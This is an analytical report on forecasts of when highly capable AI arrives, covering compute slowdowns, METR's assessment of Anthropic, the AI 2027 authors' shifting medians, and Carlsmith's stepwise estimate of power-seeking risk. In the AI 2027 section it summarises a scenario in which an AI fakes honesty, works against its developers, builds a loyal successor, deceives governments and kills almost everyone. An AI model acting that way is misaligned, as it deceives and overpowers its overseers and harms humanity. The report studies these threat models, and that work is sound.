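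The modellers also think that each doubling may come faster than the last. They argue that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point. The same reader, a physicist, objected that a finite machine always has a finite horizon, and that AI could be superhuman once its horizon was longer than a human career. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady trend with a lower required horizon was also reasonable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the parameter that controls this acceleration can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

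**Coding speed-up.** Lifland and colleagues prefer to ask how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 2x means they finish their coding in half the time. The model uses the present speed-up and its growth rate to calculate how much effective compute AI would need to do all the coding.

The third method fits a curve relating AI capability to the leading AI company's annual revenue, then uses a guess of the revenue a company would have when it has just automated coding. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

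The three methods gave similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

Lifland and colleagues also give a simple version of the speed-up method that needs only three numbers. The quantity that grows is the excess over 1x, because a speed-up of 1x means that AI isn't helping. Kokotajlo's inputs are a present speed-up of 2x, an excess that doubles every five months, and a required speed-up of 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

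months = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21.2

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives late May 2028. The following table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up is 4x | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up is 1.04x | April 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
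| Excess doubles every 10 months | March 2030 |
| Required speed-up is 32x | September 2028 |

The 4x figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from a METR study published in February 2026. METR thought they were too low, because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

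The growth rate is harder to estimate than the present speed-up. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the second survey came just after an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo uses five months because he also takes into account other researchers who think progress has been slower.

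Only a very low current speed-up or a much longer doubling time delays the Automated Coder's arrival past the start of 2030. But the calculation extrapolates a few months of data over nearly two years, and the last few coding tasks may be much harder to automate than the first ones.

### AI that does AI research

The simple extrapolation assumes a constant growth rate, while the full AI Futures Model lets AI speed up its own development. Faster coding lets researchers set up more experiments, which leads to better algorithms and better AI coders. Experiments also need chips, so after a while extra coding help makes little difference. Progress then depends more on what the modellers call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.

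If research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. If it doesn't, the acceleration gradually stops and further progress depends on more compute. In the model's simulations, the time from the first fully automated AI researcher to superintelligence ranges from months to many years. The August revision made the fastest cases less likely by including the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm becomes useful.

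Kwa's model is easier to follow because it has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its two main equations are:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

R is the rate of research, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute and S is software efficiency. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. The exponent β makes each percentage improvement harder than the last. As compute and software improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%.

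The exponent α is small, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the speed of research in this model depends mostly on compute. At 99% automation, there is a hundred times as much human labour per remaining task, but research goes only 1.6 to 5 times faster than it would with the same compute and no automation.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and most simulated histories reach it by the early to mid 2030s. Most of the probability for this milestone is therefore inside the 2030–2035 window. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, but thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

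### Why compute growth should slow around 2030

All these models depend on the supply of compute, which has been growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The world's total stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it grew.

A company can't increase its share of the world's AI compute forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, the leading companies' compute can grow no faster than total production.

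Total production would then have to speed up, and money would become the limit. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI calculates that, once the leading companies have used up their room to expand, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of current world output. By 2034 it would exceed all of current world output, an amount that only an economy already transformed by AI could pay.

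Power supplies and data centres take longer to expand than budgets. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and Meta's planned Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five.

The slowdown probably won't come much before 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looked at electric power, chip manufacturing, data and the time signals take to move through a training system, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A later Epoch AI study, *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until then. According to that study, a loss of investor confidence,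 tight regulation or shortages of chips or energy could end the trends sooner, while AI automating research could speed them up.

Progress continues during a slowdown, because even with flat spending, companies keep adding chips, the chips keep improving, and researchers can keep finding better ways to use them. Estimates of how sharp the slowdown will be vary widely. *Slowdown After 2028* has training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating about six years of recent scaling would take another 20 to 25 years. In Kwa's model, growth falls from 2.6-fold a year to twofold in 2030 and about 1.9-fold by 2035. This much gentler slowdown helps explain why Kwa's dates are so early.

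### What a slowdown does to the 2030–2035 window

To show the effect in the invented example, suppose spending on training stops growing at the start of 2030 but chips continue to improve. Training compute then grows 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, that growth is 3.6 times slower, close to the estimate in *Slowdown After 2028*.

The result depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate or their progress slows in proportion to compute. The table gives both cases and the original one, in which nothing slows.

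| From 2030 | Growth in effective compute | Chance per year in the window | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 13-fold a year | 11% | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| Only training compute slows | 6.5-fold a year | 8% | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Training compute and algorithms both slow | 2-fold a year | 3% | 33% | 15% | 51% |

In the last case, the yearly chance of arrival is 11% until 2030 and then drops to 3%, so if the milestone is not reached during the period of rapid growth, it may not be reached for a long time. For a milestone not reached by the start of 2030, the chance of arrival in the window is 84% if nothing slows and 23% if both slow.

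If compute and algorithms both slow in 2032 instead of 2030, the window's share rises from 15% to 31%. The yearly chance can also peak when effective compute grows at a constant rate. If some requirements are more likely than others, the chance falls once effective compute has passed the most likely ones.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecast has a long tail of late arrival dates partly because it expects growth in compute and the number of human researchers to slow over time.

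### Do algorithms depend on compute?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues for the last row of the table. In its model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute, and new ideas get harder to find. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon.

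The researchers checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

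Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model's arrival date for AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The four-year delay is enough to move the 50% milestone from before the 2030–2035 window to its second half.

The calculation assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

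### The reply from algorithmic progress

One reason to doubt that a compute slowdown would matter much is that better algorithms have contributed more than bigger training runs. The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. By comparison, *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI may have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train GPT-4.5, a much weaker model, in 2024.

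According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this includes the compute for the later stages of training. In a comment, Vladimir Nesov cautioned that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

Kaplan also compared models' abilities with their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

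Companies with small training runs can also scale them up. If runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP are feasible by 2030, a company using 10^26 could in principle increase its training compute 2,000-fold. At fourfold growth a year, this would take five and a half years, until the middle of 2032, and the company would have to divert the extra chips from serving customers and running experiments.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary too much to show how large its contribution will be after 2030. An older study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, while Epoch AI estimates sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold, but only for models that use less compute to match a capability an earlier model has already reached. The date of the first dangerous AI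 depends more on progress at the frontier, where developers have no earlier model with the same capability to copy.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains average only about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments covered just the first stage of training and used at most 10^19 FLOP, so the higher estimates for frontier models may reflect gains from reinforcement learning or improvements that work only at a larger scale.

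Improvements of the second kind would shrink if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes AI progress less likely to accelerate without more chips. But Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

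The more serious difficulty is that research uses compute even when training runs stay small. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, compared with the 80% in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Kaplan's figures show that capabilities can rise without larger training runs, but not what would happen if the compute for research stopped growing quickly.

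AI researchers could make up for slower growth in compute if software progress depends enough on labour. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose the growth of research compute falls from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year, as training compute did in the example. Effective labour would then have to grow an extra 1.8-fold a year to keep research output growing as before, which seems achievable if AI is doing much of the work. In Kwa's model, labour accounts for only 12% to 35% of the combined exponent, so the extra growth would have to be between 3.6-fold and about 160-fold a year. With Tadepalli's exponents, the window's share could stay near the 41% in the middle row of the table, but with labour at the 12% end of Kwa's range it would be closer to 15%.

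## Using the AI 2027 scenario and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes one way the future of AI could go, in enough detail for readers to argue with each step. It runs from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to the death of almost everyone in mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis as a game, and on comments from over 100 people.

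A scenario gives each event one date and no probability, so it can't supply f(t), the chance that a capable enough AI arrives in a given year. Each added detail also makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening as told. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goals the AI in the story develops, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any single guess will probably be wrong.

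Mass death could still be much more likely than the scenario itself, since many other sequences of events could also lead to it. We therefore can't infer a low risk from an unlikely scenario or a high risk from a vivid one.

### The dated steps

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. These are the scenario's main dates, including those in the "race" ending.

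| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster |
| March 2027 | AI can do all the coding of the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply |
| August 2027 | AI can do all the mental work of AI research as well as the best humans |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence |
| Mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases its superintelligence to the public |
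| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace deal |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

The AI becomes misaligned because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. The company also tries to train it to be honest, but can check honesty only in narrow areas, so the AI learns to look honest everywhere else. In autumn 2027 the company's researchers find signs that the AI is working against them. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the AI designs a successor that is loyal to it.

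The successor first gives excellent advice, gains the trust of the government and the armed forces, and directs the building of factories that make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. It kills people only when it no longer needs them and they are in the way of its expansion. In the other ending, "slowdown", the company brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. That ending has no mass-casualty year, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

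Taken literally, the race ending puts the AI's arrival before 2030 and the mass-casualty year inside the 2030–2035 window. But the authors thought the progress in the 2027 chapters could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031.

### The most likely year and the median

The authors set the story in 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year (the mode), though their medians were later. Lifland's median was 2031 for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing them would have been annoying. Alexander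 suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would go faster.

Many journalists missed this. After the authors published a new forecasting model in December 2025, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that they were backpedalling from a prediction that AI would probably be coding autonomously by 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists similar errors in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and other outlets. Some compared the old mode with a new median. Several attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's settings.

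The first error, measuring from mid-2027, overstates the delay by about a year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about mid-2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

The website added to the confusion by showing a third number, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. This date can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations, in which all the inputs vary. A few inputs that could plausibly be much slower can make the simulations' median later without changing the date on the website.

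### How the authors' medians moved

The AI 2027 authors have kept a public record of their median AGI forecasts, reconstructing the older ones from what they wrote at the time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians moved earlier by a year and a half that spring, and the last row subtracts that amount.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
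|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts moved even more, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November. The first two figures are rough guesses at a median, based on the probability Kokotajlo gave to 2040. The third was for the point of no return, which isn't quite the same as AGI.

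Lifland gives reasons for most of the changes. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people who work on AI tend to expect AGI too soon, and adjusted for that. By July 2022 AI had done far better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than Lifland had forecast, so Lifland moved the median ten years earlier. Lifland moved it later in mid-2025, partly because of corrections to the team's model, and again that November because of early results from the new model.

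In spring 2026 the team moved its dates earlier mainly because of progress in AI coding. It had thought that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing new measurements, Kokotajlo lowered this estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an AI would need to complete three-year tasks to automate coding, but reduced this to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

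The two forecasters were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in spring 2026. Their medians have moved in both directions since 2024, as one would expect from people responding to evidence. But the moves are large compared with the five-year window from 2030 to 2035. Lifland's median moved four years, from 2031 to 2035, in seven months.

The authors also compare the pace of real AI progress with the scenario's, and in spring 2026 they put it at about 65%. In August Lifland and colleagues raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they counted, and calculated that a steady 75% would bring automated coding in mid-2027. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% figure relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own grading, AI was then giving researchers only 17% of the speed-up predicted in the scenario.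 One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but the critic's complaint was about research speed, and nobody outside the companies had good data on that.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had examined the company from 12 August to 29 October, with what METR called unprecedented access to internal data. Mother Jones reported that four researchers did the work.

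Zvi Mowshowitz reprints long passages of the report, including a list of what the researchers could see. They had test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

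Three of the models behind this result were still unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Without the new internal models, the result is about 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published earlier.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The researchers said they would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

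They then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. They were confident that the company's training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that other causes, such as a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Staff told the researchers that AI was mostly assisting people and not yet doing much research by itself.

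Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the whole company's. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

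METR didn't expect a shortage of compute, data or ideas to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the study. It also noted that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, it said that automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

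The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its general conclusions and say which depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Even people who saw everything were unsure how to interpret it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention disagreements within METR's own team.

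Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his defence that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. METR disclosed that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. It has since changed its rules to require anyone in this position to withdraw from the work.

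### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR's report came out, the AI 2027 team moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they define as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

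In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecasts on the team and gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland moved his median for the same milestone from about 2030 to 2027.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which the team says is five months ahead of the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the team's August model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

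The team then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each extra point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
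| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that automation won't speed up progress any further, so they may give dates that are too late. Workers' reports may be too optimistic, which would make the second date too early. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on what is happening at one company.

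The last method is the most fragile. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the event selects the most extreme settings, and any error in METR's estimate then carries over into the forecast. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x. Taking 80% of the extra 0.3 gives an effect of 1.24x, which would have been much less improbable under the model. When the team also required the simulations to match an effect of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later.

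The team published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz, who also expects powerful AI soon, thought the change was in the right direction but somewhat too large, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Mowshowitz also thought forecasters should have moved their dates earlier, during the months when the companies were already reporting rapid progress.

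### Does AI do as well on real work?

The strongest evidence against such early dates comes from what AI does inside AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks, by how long the tasks would take a person. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

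Estimates from benchmark scores are roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. The original AI 2027 forecast is more than 100 times too long. Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or the scenario implied.

Closing a hundredfold gap takes less than seven doublings of task length. That is 27 months if task length doubles every four months, and almost four years if it doubles every seven. An AI expected in July 2027 would then arrive in autumn 2029 or spring 2031, so the gap could move it into the 2030–2035 window. If task lengths are growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, as Naam argues, the delay would be longer.

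An earlier analysis, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), found a much smaller gap. It estimated that the tasks AI could handle in typical work inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as those it could handle on METR's tests, and that the difference wasn't growing rapidly. When software tasks were easy to check, AI could handle ones about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. How far AI can automate AI research therefore depends on how much of that research is easy to check, which neither author measured.

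Naam's data also matter less for the November update than for the original scenario. A forecast based on task length depends on an accurate figure for the present length. METR's estimate compares an index's recent growth with its earlier growth, so it would still show an acceleration correctly if the index had always overstated AI's real abilities by the same factor. It would be misleading only if the overstatement had grown, and Naam's evidence that it has grown covers only a few months at a different company.

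OpenAI's research is harder for the team to rebut. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its progress, even though many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day and its researchers found the help valuable. If AI assistance had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, one would expect a clearer effect at OpenAI, whose models are similarly strong.

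Anthropic may use AI better, or something else may explain much of its acceleration. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The dispute is hard to settle while Anthropic keeps the most important evidence private. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

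Some researchers still expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Comparing 2027 with 2040 overstates Erdil's disagreement with the AI 2027 team, partly because full automation is a harder milestone than automating AI research. The disagreement is still large, because the team gives a higher probability to similarly capable AI arriving a year earlier.

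### The condition of no deliberate slowdown

Like the August forecasts, the November ones assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Before August 2026, some team members made this assumption and others hadn't thought much about it, so some of the change in the team's forecasts over time could come from a change in what they were forecasting.

A slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

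### How the 2030–2035 window fills and empties

The table converts each median into rough probabilities for each window. It assumes the same lognormal curve for every forecast, with a 50% chance that the wait will be between about half and twice its median length. The authors' own curves have different shapes, so the figures are only illustrative. The milestone throughout is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

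| Forecast | Starting figure | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Median 2028 | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Median December 2030 | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Median mid-2029 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Median 2031 | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Median January 2035 | 21% | 29% | 50% |
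| Lifland, spring 2026 | Median mid-2033 | 25% | 32% | 43% |
| Team, November 2026, low end | 35% before 2028 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Team, November 2026, middle | 50% before 2028 | 84% | 13% | 2% |
| Team, November 2026, high end | 65% before 2028 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

When Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025, probability shifted from the years before 2030 into the window. When Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035, the window's share hardly changed, because it gained about as much probability from earlier years as it lost to the years after 2034. The November update moved most of the window's probability to 2027, 2028 and 2029.

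The width of the curve has little effect on the result for the window. In August Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, gave automated coding a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model had given 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead lowered because they seemed overconfident. With a curve as wide as Halstead's, the middle November forecast gives 74% before 2030, 15% in the window and 10% later or never. The window gains only two percentage points, while the chance of a very late arrival roughly quadruples.

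A late forecast can put as little probability in the window as an early one. If Erdil's two figures described the same milestone, a straight line from 20% at the start of 2029 to 50% in mid-2040 would give a 23% chance of arrival before 2030, 13% in the window and 64% later. The team's middle November forecast also puts 13% in the window, but it puts most of the remaining probability before the window, while Erdil puts most of it after.

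The two forecasts have very different implications for deaths between 2030 and 2035. An AI that arrives after 2034 can't cause any of them, but one that arrives in December 2027 would kill people in mid-2030 if it waited as long as the AI in the scenario does.

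## Estimating the chance of misalignment for each arrival date

The factor m(t) is the chance that an AI arriving in year t is misaligned and takes over. No AI has taken over before, so every estimate is a judgement. Some forecasters give one figure for the whole event, while others break it into steps, which at least shows where they disagree.

### Carlsmith's steps

The best-known breakdown comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

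Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters about the same steps. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
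|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power against their developers' wishes, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
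| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Getting m(t) from the 5% estimate means leaving out steps 1 and 6. Step 1 is about arrival, which f(t) already covers. Step 6 is mostly a moral question, and m(t) covers only the loss of control. Multiplying steps 2 to 5 gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or 8.3%. The superforecasters' medians for the same four steps give 0.65%.

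The next table starts from Carlsmith's 8.3% and replaces one of his numbers at a time with the superforecasters'.

| Change | m |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Incentives, 80% to 90% | 9.4% |
| Difficulty of alignment, 40% to 58% | 12.1% |
| Trillion-dollar failures, 65% to 25% | 3.2% |
| Permanent loss of power, 40% to 5% | 1.0% |
| All four | 0.65% |

The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, but their final figure was much lower because they expected people to stop a misaligned AI before it took over. In effect, they agreed fairly closely with him about the technology but disagreed about how well the world would respond to an emergency.

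In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the overall probability to above 10%. If his figures for steps 1 and 6 stayed the same, this implies an m above 16%. He was already unsure of his numbers before then. When he entered low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Can a chain of steps be trusted?

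Critics call the main danger the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who is reluctant to give any step a 95% probability will get a lower product just by adding steps. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are.

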